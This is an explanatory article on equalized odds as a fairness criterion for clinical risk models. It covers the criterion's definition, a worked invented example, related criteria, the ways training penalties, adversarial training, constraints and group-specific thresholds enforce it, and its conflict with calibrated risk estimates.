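# Equalized odds as a fairness constraint in clinical risk prediction

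## What does equalized odds ask of a clinical risk model?

Equalized odds is a statistical fairness criterion that a predictive model meets when it makes errors at the same rates in every group compared, such as men and women, or patients of different race or ethnicity. In medicine it applies to clinical risk models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one within some period. Three computer scientists proposed the criterion in 2016 and tested it on credit scores, and researchers at Stanford University applied it to heart disease two years later. Developers can bring a model closer to meeting it by adding a penalty for unequal error rates to the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. Whether they should is disputed, largely because equalizing error rates tends to conflict with estimating risk accurately.

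### From a predicted risk to a decision

A risk model uses information in a patient's health record, such as age, diagnoses and test results, to produce a predicted probability, say 12%. Someone must then choose a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which clinicians recommend a test or treatment. The threshold can be low for a cheap and harmless treatment but should be high for an operation with serious risks.

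An invented example of 200 patients, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, illustrates the remaining terms. A model assigns each patient a 5%, 20% or 40% risk of some disease, and clinicians offer a preventive drug to patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. The model therefore "flags" everyone with a score of 20% or 40%.

| Predicted risk | Group A: patients | Group A: fell ill | Group B: patients | Group B: fell ill |
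|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 80 | 4 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 100 | 10 |

The base rate is the proportion of a group that has the outcome, which is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. A model is calibrated when predicted risk matches observed risk. Among patients with a score of 5%, two of 40 in group A and four of 80 in group B fell ill, which is 5% in each group. Predicted and observed risk also match in the other rows, so this model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

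The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. In group A, 20 people fell ill and the model had flagged 18 of them, or 90%. In group B, it had flagged 6 of 10, or 60%. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses, which was 10% in group A and 40% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of patients *without* the outcome whom the model flags, which was 42 of 80 in group A (52.5%) and 14 of 90 in group B (about 16%).

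So the model violates both conditions of equalized odds. Patients who will fall ill are four times as likely to go without the drug if they are in group B, and patients who will stay well are more than three times as likely to take it unnecessarily if they are in group A.

The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is 0.74 in group A and 0.73 in group B. The error rates differ widely between the groups even though the model ranks patients about equally well within each group and its predicted risks are all correct.

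*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes true positive rates of 90% and 60% in disease detection as a severe disparity, on the ground that truly sick people should have an equal chance of a correct diagnosis whatever their group. The example here has the same two rates, but the four missed patients in group B had scores of 5%, as did 76 others in the group who stayed well, and clinicians treated everyone with the same risk alike. Group B has more missed cases because more of its disease occurs in people who look low-risk.

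### The definition, at one threshold and at all of them

The formal definition comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y for the true outcome (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not), Ŷ for the yes-or-no prediction and G for the patient's group. The prediction satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ is independent of G, given Y. For any two groups a and b this means

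Equalized odds requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y) for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The equation compares true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. The average prediction may still differ between groups, but by no more than the outcome rate does. A perfect model would flag 20 people in group A and 10 in group B and still satisfy the criterion, because both groups would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

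A model with equal error rates at a threshold of 10% may have unequal error rates at 30%. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, therefore distinguish the threshold-based criterion above from a threshold-free one, which replaces Ŷ with the predicted risk itself. The threshold-free criterion requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group among patients who have the outcome, and also among patients who do not. The invented model falls well short of this, since 60% of the people who fell ill in group A had a score of 40%, compared with 40% of those in group B.

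An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, and the AUROC is the area under it. Threshold-free equalized odds holds exactly when all groups have identical ROC curves, meaning that a given threshold lands on the same point of the curve for every group. Hardt and colleagues distinguish identical curves from "matching" curves, which trace the same line but reach a given point at different thresholds. With matching curves, a developer can equalize the error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but a single shared threshold leaves them unequal. Equal AUROCs are a much weaker condition than either, since two curves can cross, as those of groups A and B do, and still enclose the same area.

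### Neighbouring criteria

Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates across groups. In the example, clinicians could achieve this by raising the threshold for group A to 30%, which would lower its true positive rate to 60%, the same as group B's. The false positive rates would still differ (22.5% versus 16%), so equalized odds would not be met. Awkwardly, 30 people in group A with a 20% risk would also lose the offer of the drug, while 10 people in group B with the same risk would keep it.

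Demographic parity requires that the model flag the same share of each group, sick or not. The example has 60% against 20%. Even a perfect model fails this test wherever base rates differ. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a model can satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together only if the base rates are equal or the model is guessing at random. The algebra is short. The share of a group that a model flags equals

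base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

If two groups have the same error rates, the difference between their shares of patients flagged is the difference in their base rates multiplied by the gap between the true and false positive rates. The model therefore flags equal shares only if the base rates are equal or if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, which would make it no better than chance.

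Group calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same observed risk in every group. The invented model meets this requirement in every row but fails equalized odds. This is typical, since a calibrated score generally has unequal error rates across groups when their base rates differ.

### Where the criterion came from

Hardt and colleagues wrote about lending, hiring, education and other fields covered by anti-discrimination law. They objected that demographic parity lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. They wanted a criterion that would be easier to meet with a more accurate model.

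"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with applicants in four racial groups, to compute how much of the maximum possible profit a lender would keep under different rules. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3%, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because credit scores predicted default better for white applicants than for others, and the stricter rule stops the lender from profiting from that extra accuracy. In general, an equalized odds classifier can do no better than the data allow for the group that is hardest to predict.

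Hardt and colleagues saw this as an advantage of equalized odds, because a lender that loses money on poor predictions for a minority group has a reason to collect better data on that group. The argument is somewhat weaker in a clinic, where less accurate predictions mostly harm patients, who take a drug they do not need or miss one that they do.

Hardt and colleagues concluded that violating equalized odds is a reason to investigate a score further but doesn't prove it unfair, and that satisfying the criterion doesn't prove it fair. In lending, for example, one score might rely partly on the language an applicant speaks at home, which is a stand-in for ethnicity and has no further bearing on repayment. Another might rely only on income, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between ethnic groups. Only the first looks like profiling. Yet Hardt and colleagues constructed versions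 of the two cases in which score, outcome and group have exactly the same joint distribution, so no test that uses only those three quantities can tell them apart.

### From credit scores to heart disease

American doctors deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs such as statins often used the Pooled Cohort Equations, a formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary disease from nine clinical measurements. Its developers pooled data from five US cohorts of white and Black patients, most of whom were white. Later studies found that the formula overestimated risk in women and in Chinese patients, and underestimated it in Korean women.

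*Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues, 2019; preprint 2018) started from that record. A patient whose risk the formula overstates may suffer side effects from unnecessary treatment, and one whose risk it understates may have a heart attack that a drug would have prevented. The researchers wanted no group to bear more than its share of these errors. To their knowledge, nobody had examined how far a model built from the thousands of variables in electronic health records could satisfy equalized odds.

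Pfohl and colleagues considered demographic parity but judged it of limited use in medicine, because it may keep a model from using clinical features associated with both group and disease. In their records of 250,509 Stanford patients, about 0.6% of those aged 40 to 55 had a cardiovascular event during follow-up, compared with 4% of those aged 75 or over. Demographic parity across age groups would require a model to flag the same share of each group. Equalized odds allows the shares to differ, because it compares patients who had an event only with others who had one, and patients who stayed well only with others who stayed well. Pfohl and colleagues aimed for the threshold-free version, so that doctors could later change the threshold without making the error rates unequal across groups. For the single-threshold version, they used a predicted risk of 7.5%, in keeping with the statin guidelines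 of the time.

One step in the reasoning is weak, because overestimated and underestimated risks are failures of calibration, whereas equalized odds constrains error rates. The invented model above estimates everyone's risk correctly and still violates the criterion. A developer could therefore fix the problem that Pfohl and colleagues found in the Pooled Cohort Equations and still have unequal error rates. Their own model narrowed most of the gaps but had a lower AUROC. They advised caution with the metric because, if the data are inadequate to predict well for one group, the criterion limits performance for all the others to that level, much as in the credit-score result.

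### How clinical researchers use it now

Equalized odds is common in research on fairness but rare in research that produces risk models. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 papers. Of the 435 that compared groups, 346 compared some measure of performance, the family that includes equalized odds and equal opportunity, and only 14 considered calibration. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, none of which evaluated a fairness metric. Reporting is only a little better in palliative care, where 8 of the 121 studies in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* explicitly reported on equity in model performance and 105 did not mention equity.

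*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that set out to reduce bias, published up to November 2022. Only three measured equalized odds, while six measured equal opportunity and eight measured calibration. None of the 35 tested its method in real clinical use.

In the most thorough appraisal, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2014 to October 2024 and extracted 63 fairness metrics from 42 studies. Only 19 of the metrics had been developed explicitly for health care. Matos and colleagues rate equalized odds "inadvisable despite being widely used in the literature". They argue that it is unclear how to combine its two error rates into one measure, and that the name is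 misleading because the criterion compares rates, not odds. Equalized odds also conflicts with predictive parity, the requirement that flagged patients be equally likely to have the disease in every group, whenever base rates differ. (In the invented example, predictive parity holds exactly because, in each group, 30% of flagged patients fell ill.) Matos and colleagues also distrust any metric that depends on a threshold, because researchers often choose the threshold arbitrarily.

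Some of these objections are more serious than others. A developer can avoid the problem of combining rates by reporting both rates for each group, a practice Matos and colleagues accept with caution. The objection that the threshold is arbitrary is weaker where a guideline sets it, as one did for statins. The conflict with predictive parity is harder to avoid, and it matters most to a developer who wants to train a model to satisfy equalized odds rather than just report on it.

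They recommend instead comparing AUROCs and checking calibration in each group or, where clinical usefulness is the question, comparing net benefit, which subtracts false positives, weighted by their harm, from true positives. They also report the view that all groups should reach a minimum acceptable performance, and prefer it to parity at all costs. The invented model would easily pass the AUROC and calibration checks while missing 40% of the cases in group B, so anyone who cares about missed cases will still want to see the true positive rates.

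Error rates are measured against the recorded outcome, so any criterion that compares them also relies on that outcome being accurate. Matos and colleagues say this should be settled first. They warn of a widely used American model that Obermeyer and colleagues investigated in 2019. Its developers had used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs, and because Black patients had had less access to care, the model underestimated how ill they were. Equal error rates in predicting cost would not have fixed this. A prostate biopsy, by contrast, reliably shows whether a man has cancer, and Matos and colleagues think comparing performance between groups is justified there, though the comparison can still miss unequal access to follow-up tests.

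Some developers do not choose one fairness criterion. The audit software in *KAISEN* (2026) computes demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups, and the hospital decides which violations are clinically unacceptable.

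## How is an equalized-odds penalty added to training?

Developers can build equalized odds into a model's training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn a patient's record into a score, to minimize the loss, a measure of how poorly the scores fit the outcomes in past records. For a yes-or-no outcome, the loss is usually the cross-entropy. For each patient, it adds minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A patient who fell ill adds 0.51 to the total if the score was 0.60 and 0.92 if it was 0.40.

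The fairness penalty is a second term. In their 2020 comparison of penalties, Pfohl and colleagues wrote the objective in its general form:

minimize (average prediction loss) + λ × R

R measures how far the model is from equalized odds. It is zero when the model meets the criterion and positive otherwise. The developer sets the penalty weight λ ≥ 0, and λ = 0 gives the unconstrained model.

The same algorithm that would have minimized the loss alone minimizes the sum. It is usually a form of gradient descent, which takes a random batch of patients, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this thousands of times. R therefore needs a usable slope, meaning that a small change in the scores has to produce a small change in R. An error rate lacks such a slope because it changes only when a patient's score crosses the threshold. The main ways of measuring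 the violation address this problem differently.

### Comparing average scores

The simplest measure compares mean scores. Write m¹ for the mean score of all patients who had the outcome and m¹ₖ for the mean among those in group k. Write m⁰ and m⁰ₖ for the same means among patients who did not have it. The penalty is

R = Σₖ (m¹ₖ − m¹)² + Σₖ (m⁰ₖ − m⁰)²

where each sum runs over the groups. Dropping the second sum gives a penalty for equal opportunity.

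Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of patients with the outcome and equal numbers without it. Among patients with the outcome, the mean score is 0.60 in A and 0.40 in B. The mean across both groups is 0.50, so each group differs from it by 0.10, and the squared differences add up to 0.02. Among patients without the outcome, the means are 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B, the mean across both groups is 0.15, and the squared differences add up to 0.005. Adding the two sums gives R = 0.025.

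With λ = 1 the penalty adds 0.025 to the loss, and with λ = 10 it adds 0.25. If one patient in five has the outcome, an uninformative model that gives every patient a score of 20% has a cross-entropy of 0.50, so the penalty is 5% of that loss at λ = 1 and half of it at λ = 10.

Training can reduce R by lowering one group's mean or raising the other's. The first sum drops from 0.02 to 0.005 if A's mean among patients with the outcome falls from 0.60 to 0.50, or if B's mean rises from 0.40 to 0.50 instead. R depends only on the gap between the groups' means, so it has the same value whether doctors catch more of B's cases or miss more of A's.

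The prediction loss does distinguish the two. A patient who falls ill adds less to it at a higher score, so raising the scores of B's future cases would lower both the prediction loss and the penalty. But if the data allowed the model to pick out those patients, unconstrained training would already have raised their scores. The remaining options are to raise B's scores more broadly, including those of people who will stay well, to lower A's scores, or to make the scores less informative in both groups. Training converges on whichever mixture adds least to the prediction loss.

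Group size affects that mixture. If A supplied nine in ten of the patients with the outcome, their overall mean would be 0.58, and the first sum would be 0.033 instead of 0.02. Moving either group's mean toward the other's by the same amount would still reduce the penalty equally. But moving A's mean would require changing nine times as many scores, which would increase prediction loss more, so training will tend to move B's. Real data can be more lopsided. The Stanford hospital records that Pfohl and colleagues used in 2020 covered 107,359 white patients and 7,813 Black patients.

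They also computed their penalties on the logarithms of the scores, which matters when the outcome is rare. Scores of 1% and 2% differ by 0.01, and squaring that difference would add only about 0.001 to the loss even with λ = 10. The logarithms of those scores differ by 0.69, as much as those of 20% and 40%.

Several recent papers also compare group means but calculate the penalty differently. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) takes the variance of the group means within each outcome class and adds the two variances. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label each pixel of an image, adds absolute differences instead of squared ones. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only gaps in the true positive rate. Among patients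 with the outcome, it subtracts each group's mean score from that of a reference group, in this case white patients, and gives every group its own λ. The four versions give very different numbers for the example when A is the reference group.

| Measure of violation | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Squared differences from everyone's mean, summed | 0.025 |
| Variance of the group means, summed over the two outcomes | 0.0125 |
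| Absolute differences between the groups, summed | 0.30 |
| Reference group's mean minus the other group's, patients with the outcome only | 0.20 |

A λ of 1 in one paper is therefore not comparable with a λ of 1 in another. The versions also behave differently as the gap closes. When the gap shrinks to a tenth, a squared penalty shrinks to a hundredth, so the incentive to reduce the gap further weakens near equality, whereas with an absolute penalty it stays constant until the gap is gone.

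The penalty in the kidney study uses a signed difference, so it turns negative and becomes a reward once the other group's scores overtake the reference group's. Nakamoto and colleagues note that for extremely large weights, the loss is smallest when every reference patient has a score of 0 and every patient in the other groups has a score of 1. Their method therefore depends on choosing the weights well.

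*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty that uses two group averages from each batch. It finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest mean score, which would be B in the example, and the group whose healthy patients have the highest mean score, which would be A. The penalty grows when B's lowest-scoring sick patients score below the highest-scoring healthy patients of any group, and when A's highest-scoring healthy patients score above the lowest-scoring sick patients of any group. Lowering the scores of sick patients in A, the better-off group, doesn't reduce the penalty and can increase it.

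The method searches for the worst-off group across age bands, racial groups and sexes together, so a single pair of λ values covers all three attributes. On 3,300 retinal images, it cut a measure of disparity from 0.35 to 0.23 and lowered AUROC by 0.006. It trains the model to better separate sick from healthy patients in the groups where it does worst, which usually narrows the gaps in error rates but does not require them to close.

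### Comparing whole distributions

Two groups can have the same mean score but very different error rates. Suppose two patients who fell ill in one group had scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and two who fell ill in another group both had scores of 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so a penalty on the difference in means is zero. But at a threshold of 0.3, the model flags half of the cases in the first group and all of them in the second.

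The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the scores. It relies on a kernel, a formula that rates how similar two scores are. The Gaussian kernel, usually written exp(−γ(z − z′)²) for scores z and z′, gives 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 along a bell-shaped curve as they move apart. The number γ sets how fast it falls. The MMD penalty uses this quantity:

(average similarity within the first set of scores) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

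If both sets come from the same distribution, scores are on average as similar across sets as within them, so the terms cancel. In the example of four patients, with γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.76 within the first group, 1 within the second and 0.85 between them. The result is about 0.06, so the MMD detects a difference that the means don't show.

To penalize violations of equalized odds, a developer computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between each group's scores and all patients' scores, separately for patients who had the outcome and those who did not, and adds up the results. With unlimited data, the sum is zero only when all groups have the same score distribution within each outcome category, which means equalized odds holds at every threshold. With limited data, the estimate tends to be slightly too high.

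*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used this as its main equalized-odds penalty for models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, trained on insurance records of 5.8 million Americans. Its groups combined race or ethnicity with sex, and each training step used a batch of 512 patients. A random batch would contain about seven Asian men, only about one of whom would have a known ten-year outcome. Any single comparison involving such a small group is very noisy, so the penalty has to rely on averaging over thousands of steps.

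### Comparing error rates at a threshold

When a guideline fixes the threshold, a developer may prefer to penalize differences between groups in the error rates at that threshold. The true positive rate is the average, over patients with the outcome, of a step function that equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The false positive rate is the same average over patients without the outcome. The step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero there and gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the scores. With a threshold of 7.5%, for example, raising a patient's score from 5% to 6% changes neither rate.

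The remedy is to replace the step with a smooth curve. Let z be the score minus the threshold. Pfohl and colleagues describe three substitutes in the 2022 study:

- The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold.
- The scaled softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ)/ln 2, equals 1 at the threshold and never falls below the step.
- The hinge, max(0, 1 + z), also never falls below the step, but has a corner.

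The penalty is then the squared difference between each group's smoothed rate and the whole population's, summed over groups and over both rates. Their experiments used the softplus at risks of 7.5% and 20%, the two thresholds in American statin guidelines.

How closely a sigmoid approximates the step depends on the scale of z, and the fit can be poor on raw probabilities. If z is the score minus a threshold of 7.5%, it ranges only from −0.075 to 0.925, and the sigmoid rises from 0.48 to 0.72 in almost a straight line. The penalty would then depend very little on the threshold and would come close to comparing mean scores. It works better to define z as the logarithm of the score minus the logarithm of the threshold, so that a patient at twice the threshold counts as 0.67 and one at half of it as 0.33. Multiplying z by a large number makes the curve steeper at the threshold, but the slope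 then vanishes again for patients far from it.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that a model that satisfies a smoothed version of a constraint may violate the real one, or may satisfy it by a wider margin than necessary and lose accuracy. A developer who uses a smoothed penalty should therefore count the actual errors at the decision threshold after training.

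### Training against an adversary

The fourth approach has no formula for the gap. A second neural network, the discriminator or adversary, tries to work out a patient's group from the score. In the 2019 study of heart disease, Pfohl and colleagues gave the discriminator two inputs, the model's score (on the log-odds scale) and whether the patient went on to have a cardiovascular event. Training alternated between two steps:

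1. Adjust the discriminator so that it guesses the group more accurately.
2. Adjust the risk model to minimize its own prediction loss minus λ times the discriminator's loss.

Because of the minus sign, the risk model does better when the discriminator does worse. In the earlier example, a discriminator given a score of 0.65 for a patient with the outcome should guess group A. Training shifts the scores until they no longer help the discriminator guess the group. When its best possible prediction is each group's share of the patients with that outcome, the score contains no further information about group, as threshold-free equalized odds requires.

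The discriminator needs the true outcome as an input. If one group has more disease, its scores should be higher on average, and a discriminator given only the score could use this difference to predict the group. Training would then remove the difference, which amounts to pursuing demographic parity. The quantum-imaging paper mentioned above uses an adversary that predicts the group from the network's internal representation of the image, and tests it both alone and together with the variance penalty.

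If the adversary can't find differences between groups, that is only weak evidence that none remain, since it may be too small or badly trained to detect them. Pfohl and colleagues therefore measured the remaining gaps separately with the earth mover's distance, which reflects how much of one distribution of scores would have to move, and how far, to match another. The method also has many settings, and for each model they tried 100 random combinations of the sizes of both networks, their learning rates and λ. They trained separate models for race, gender and age.

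### Choosing λ

The data don't determine the right λ, so researchers usually train the same model many times with different values. In their 2020 comparison, Pfohl and colleagues tried ten values from 0.001 to 10, each about 2.8 times the last. They did this for 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute and six kinds of penalty, or 1,500 configurations in total. They kept the network size and learning rate they had tuned for the unconstrained model, and stopped each training run when the penalized total stopped improving on held-out patients. Reusing the tuned size and learning rate saves a lot of computing but may slightly favour the unconstrained model.

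A larger λ usually narrows the gap, but not always. In a hospital readmission model with a penalty for unequal true positive rates between the sexes, the gap was slightly larger at λ = 10 than with no penalty.

The sweep produces a family of models, from which one must be chosen. The 2020 and 2022 studies did not choose one, because their purpose was to show the whole range. In the heart-disease study, Pfohl and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how best to choose. They took the model with the most closely aligned scores among those with an AUROC above 0.7 on validation patients. The floor of 0.7 was a matter of judgement, and their age model fell slightly below it on the test patients, with an AUROC of 0.694.

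Nakamoto and colleagues automated the choice for three groups at once. They drew random sets of weights, one each for Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients, fitted a model for each set, and ranked the models by

α × (remaining gap in true positive rates) + (1 − α) × (accuracy lost)

where lower is better. They expressed the gap as a share of the unpenalized model's gap, and the accuracy lost as a share of the distance between the unpenalized model's accuracy and 50%. The user picks α, between 0 and 1, to say how much fairness matters.

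The accuracy term does little to guard against useless models when the outcome is rare. Of the 67,901 patients in the study, 2,817 developed end-stage kidney disease, so a model that flagged nobody would be right for 96% of patients. It would also have no gap, since it would miss every case in every group. For any value of α, the formula would rank this model above the unpenalized one, which was 95% accurate. Nakamoto and colleagues also reported sensitivity, which exposes such models, but a developer who relied on the ranking alone could be misled. Replacing accuracy with the cross-entropy would remove the problem.

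### Patients lost to follow-up

For a ten-year risk, many outcomes are unknown because patients change insurer, die of something else or start treatment before the ten years are up. This censoring affected about 82% of the patients in the 2022 study. Discarding censored patients would leave too high a proportion of heart attacks in the data, because a patient who has a heart attack in year two is kept even if they would have left in year five, whereas a patient without one is kept only if they stay for all ten years.

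The correction, inverse probability of censoring weighting, weights each patient with a known outcome by the inverse of the probability that the outcome would be known. If 80% of similar patients were still under observation in year two, a patient who had a heart attack that year counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. If only 20% were still under observation after ten years, a patient who reached that point without an event counts as five. Patients with unknown outcomes count as zero. Pfohl and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a separate neural network and applied the weights to both the prediction loss and the penalty. In the MMD, each pair of patients is weighted by the product of their two weights. In the true positive rate, each patient with the outcome is counted by their own weight.

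The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, leaving the data is unrelated to the risk of the outcome. That is a strong assumption here, because starting a statin counted as censoring, and doctors prescribe statins to patients they think are at high risk. The weights correct for this only to the extent that the records include whatever prompted the prescription. They also make estimates for small groups noisier. Among patients whose race or ethnicity was recorded as "other", about 94% of outcomes were unknown, so each patient with a known outcome represented about 16 people.

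The earlier heart-disease study made no such correction. Pfohl and colleagues labelled a patient positive if a cardiovascular event occurred at any point in follow-up, which averaged 2.9 years. They still measured error rates at a 7.5% threshold, which the guidelines meant for ten-year risk, so the cut-off was much stricter in their data than in a clinic.

### Constraints instead of penalties

A developer can also set the largest acceptable gap and search for the most accurate model within that limit. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) expresses equalized odds as a list of inequalities. For each group and each outcome, the share of patients flagged may differ from the share flagged among all patients with that outcome by no more than a small allowance. Each gap needs two inequalities, one for each direction, so two groups and two outcomes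 need eight.

The algorithm finds the penalty weights itself by treating training as a game between two players. One player picks the classifier that minimizes error plus a penalty for each violated inequality. The other raises the penalties on inequalities that are still violated. If a group's true positive rate lags, the penalty for missing its cases goes up, and the next classifier misses fewer of them. Each round is an ordinary classification problem in which some patients count for more than others, so any standard learning method that accepts patient weights works. The group label is needed in training but not when the model is in use.

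The result is a collection of classifiers, and the algorithm draws one at random for each prediction. Cotter and colleagues explain that this may be unavoidable for neural networks because the game may not settle on a single model, and training can swing back and forth between solutions. An equilibrium always exists when random mixtures are allowed. They show how to reduce the mixture to at most one more model than there are constraints, which means up to 17 models for equalized odds across four groups. Unlike a smoothed penalty, their method uses the smooth version of the step function only for the model's updates, which need a slope, and sets the penalty weights from the actual error counts.

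Randomness is awkward in a clinic because the same patient, with the same test results, could get a recommendation for a drug on Monday and against it on Tuesday. Cotter and colleagues also tested versions that end with a single model, but these lack the mathematical guarantees. Agarwal and colleagues' method has two further drawbacks for medicine. It produces a yes-or-no decision where doctors often want a risk estimate, and its inequalities can't express calibration.

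Researchers disagree about whether constraints or penalties are easier to use. Cotter and colleagues found constraints cleaner because each has an absolute meaning. A requirement that a classifier catch 80% of cases in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are, whereas several penalty weights can interact unpredictably. Nakamoto and colleagues prefer penalties, which set how much accuracy to trade for fairness and which standard software can minimize. They note that every penalized model also solves some constrained problem. The converse can fail for neural networks, where there may be an allowed gap that no λ produces.

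On the kidney data, the constrained models that Nakamoto and colleagues tried either missed at least 86% of cases or were only 40% accurate. However, they tested one dataset with one software package, largely on its default settings. Cotter and colleagues make the stronger case on interpretability, since a hospital committee can debate whether true positive rates should be within five percentage points of each other but would have little basis for debating a λ of 0.3. Work on constraints continues outside medicine. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) aim for limits that still hold when the proportions of the groups change.

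### Separate thresholds after training

The oldest method does not change training. Hardt and colleagues take a finished score and choose a threshold for each group so that the error rates match. This is enough for equal opportunity, as the move to a 30% threshold for group A showed earlier. Equalized odds requires both the true positive and false positive rates to match, and a single threshold per group can achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves cross, which may not be at a useful threshold.

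Elsewhere the method has to randomize some treatment decisions. The developer sets two thresholds for a group, and clinicians treat everyone above the upper one, nobody below the lower one, and a random share of the patients in between. This moves the group to a point below its own ROC curve, where its true and false positive rates can match those of a group that the model predicts less well.

In the previous section's invented model of 200 patients, for example, the two groups' ROC curves cross at a true positive rate of 66.25% and a false positive rate of 28.75%, if straight lines join the points on each curve. The model has only three scores, so reaching even this point requires random selection in both groups. In group A, clinicians would offer the drug to everyone with a 40% risk and to a random 21% of those with a 20% risk. In group B, they would offer it to everyone with a 20% or 40%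 risk and to a random 16% of those with a 5% risk. About 24 of the 30 people in group A with a 20% risk would go without the drug, while 12 or 13 people in group B with a 5% risk would get it.

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting the best possible risk score in this way yields the best possible equalized-odds classifier, so a model that produced that score would need no change to its training. But such a score must use all the information in the data, including the patient's group. A real model's score loses some of that information, and thresholds can't recover it. Agarwal and colleagues add that the method requires the patient's group at the time of prediction, which may not be available. Pfohl and colleagues chose penalties for the 2022 study partly because they expected penalties to balance performance and fairness better when data are limited.

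Separate thresholds remain popular because they work with any model, including one that a hospital has bought and cannot retrain. Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues applied Hardt's procedure to models trained on intensive-care records in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP* (2020). The procedure generally narrowed the gaps between groups and lowered the AUROC. Both effects were smaller when they adjusted the scores rather than yes-or-no predictions.

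Some recent studies apply equalized odds more loosely. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* describes software that detects stigmatizing wording in clinical notes. Its developers searched a grid of threshold pairs for the smallest gap in false positive rates, but equalized odds also requires equal true positive rates. They used the model's training records for this search, where error rates tend to be lower than on new patients. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* reports thresholds for each subgroup, tuned to match the overall true and false positive rates. The validation set had 126 people, and only four of them were 80 or older.

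## Why do equal error rates conflict with accurate risk estimates?

The methods described so far narrow gaps in error rates, but most of them also make risk estimates worse, largely for an arithmetic reason. When a disease is more common in one group than in another and a test has the same error rates in both, the same test result corresponds to a different risk of disease in each group.

### One test in two groups

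*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) illustrates this with a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity (one minus the false positive rate) of 80%. Among 100 patients with a base rate of 20%, the test flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 16 of the 80 who are well. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are ill, is therefore 50%. With a base rate of 30%, the same test flags 24 of the 30 who are ill and 14 of the 70 who are well, so the PPV is about 63%.

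A developer could instead adjust the test in the second group until its results indicated the same risk as in the first. The test would then have to flag many more people, and its false positive rate would almost double.

| | 20% ill | 30% ill, same error rates | 30% ill, same meaning of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 16 | 24 | 27 |
| Ill and missed | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Well and flagged | 16 | 14 | 27 |
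| Well and not flagged | 64 | 56 | 43 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| PPV | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Share ill among the unflagged | 6% | 10% | 6% |

(The last column shows whole patients, but its percentages come from the unrounded numbers.)

If a biopsy is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is at least 55%, a positive result justifies a biopsy in the middle column but not in the first, even though the test is equally sensitive and specific in both.

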